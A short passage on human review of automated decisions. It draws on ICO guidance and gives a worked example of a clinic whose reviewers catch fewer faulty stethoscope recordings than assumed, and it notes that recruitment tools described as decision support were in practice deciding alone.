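ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to agree in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long it can last. If people are less accurate than the system, as the clinic's physicians are, returning entirely to manual work could do more harm than the failed review. The clinic should therefore send physicians only the recordings affected by the failure, or postpone those results until it has fixed the problem.

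If none of this works, the organisation should stop counting the review as a safeguard. Suppose a clinic gets 200 recordings a year from stethoscopes whose sound has changed, and had assumed that reviewers would catch 85% of them, so that 30 would get through. At the measured rate of 45%, 110 get through, and at the bottom of the confidence interval, 148 do. The clinic has to decide whether it would still use the system on those recordings with no reviewer.

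ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it examined described their automated recruitment tools as decision support, mainly because they believed people were meaningfully involved. But the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions alone.
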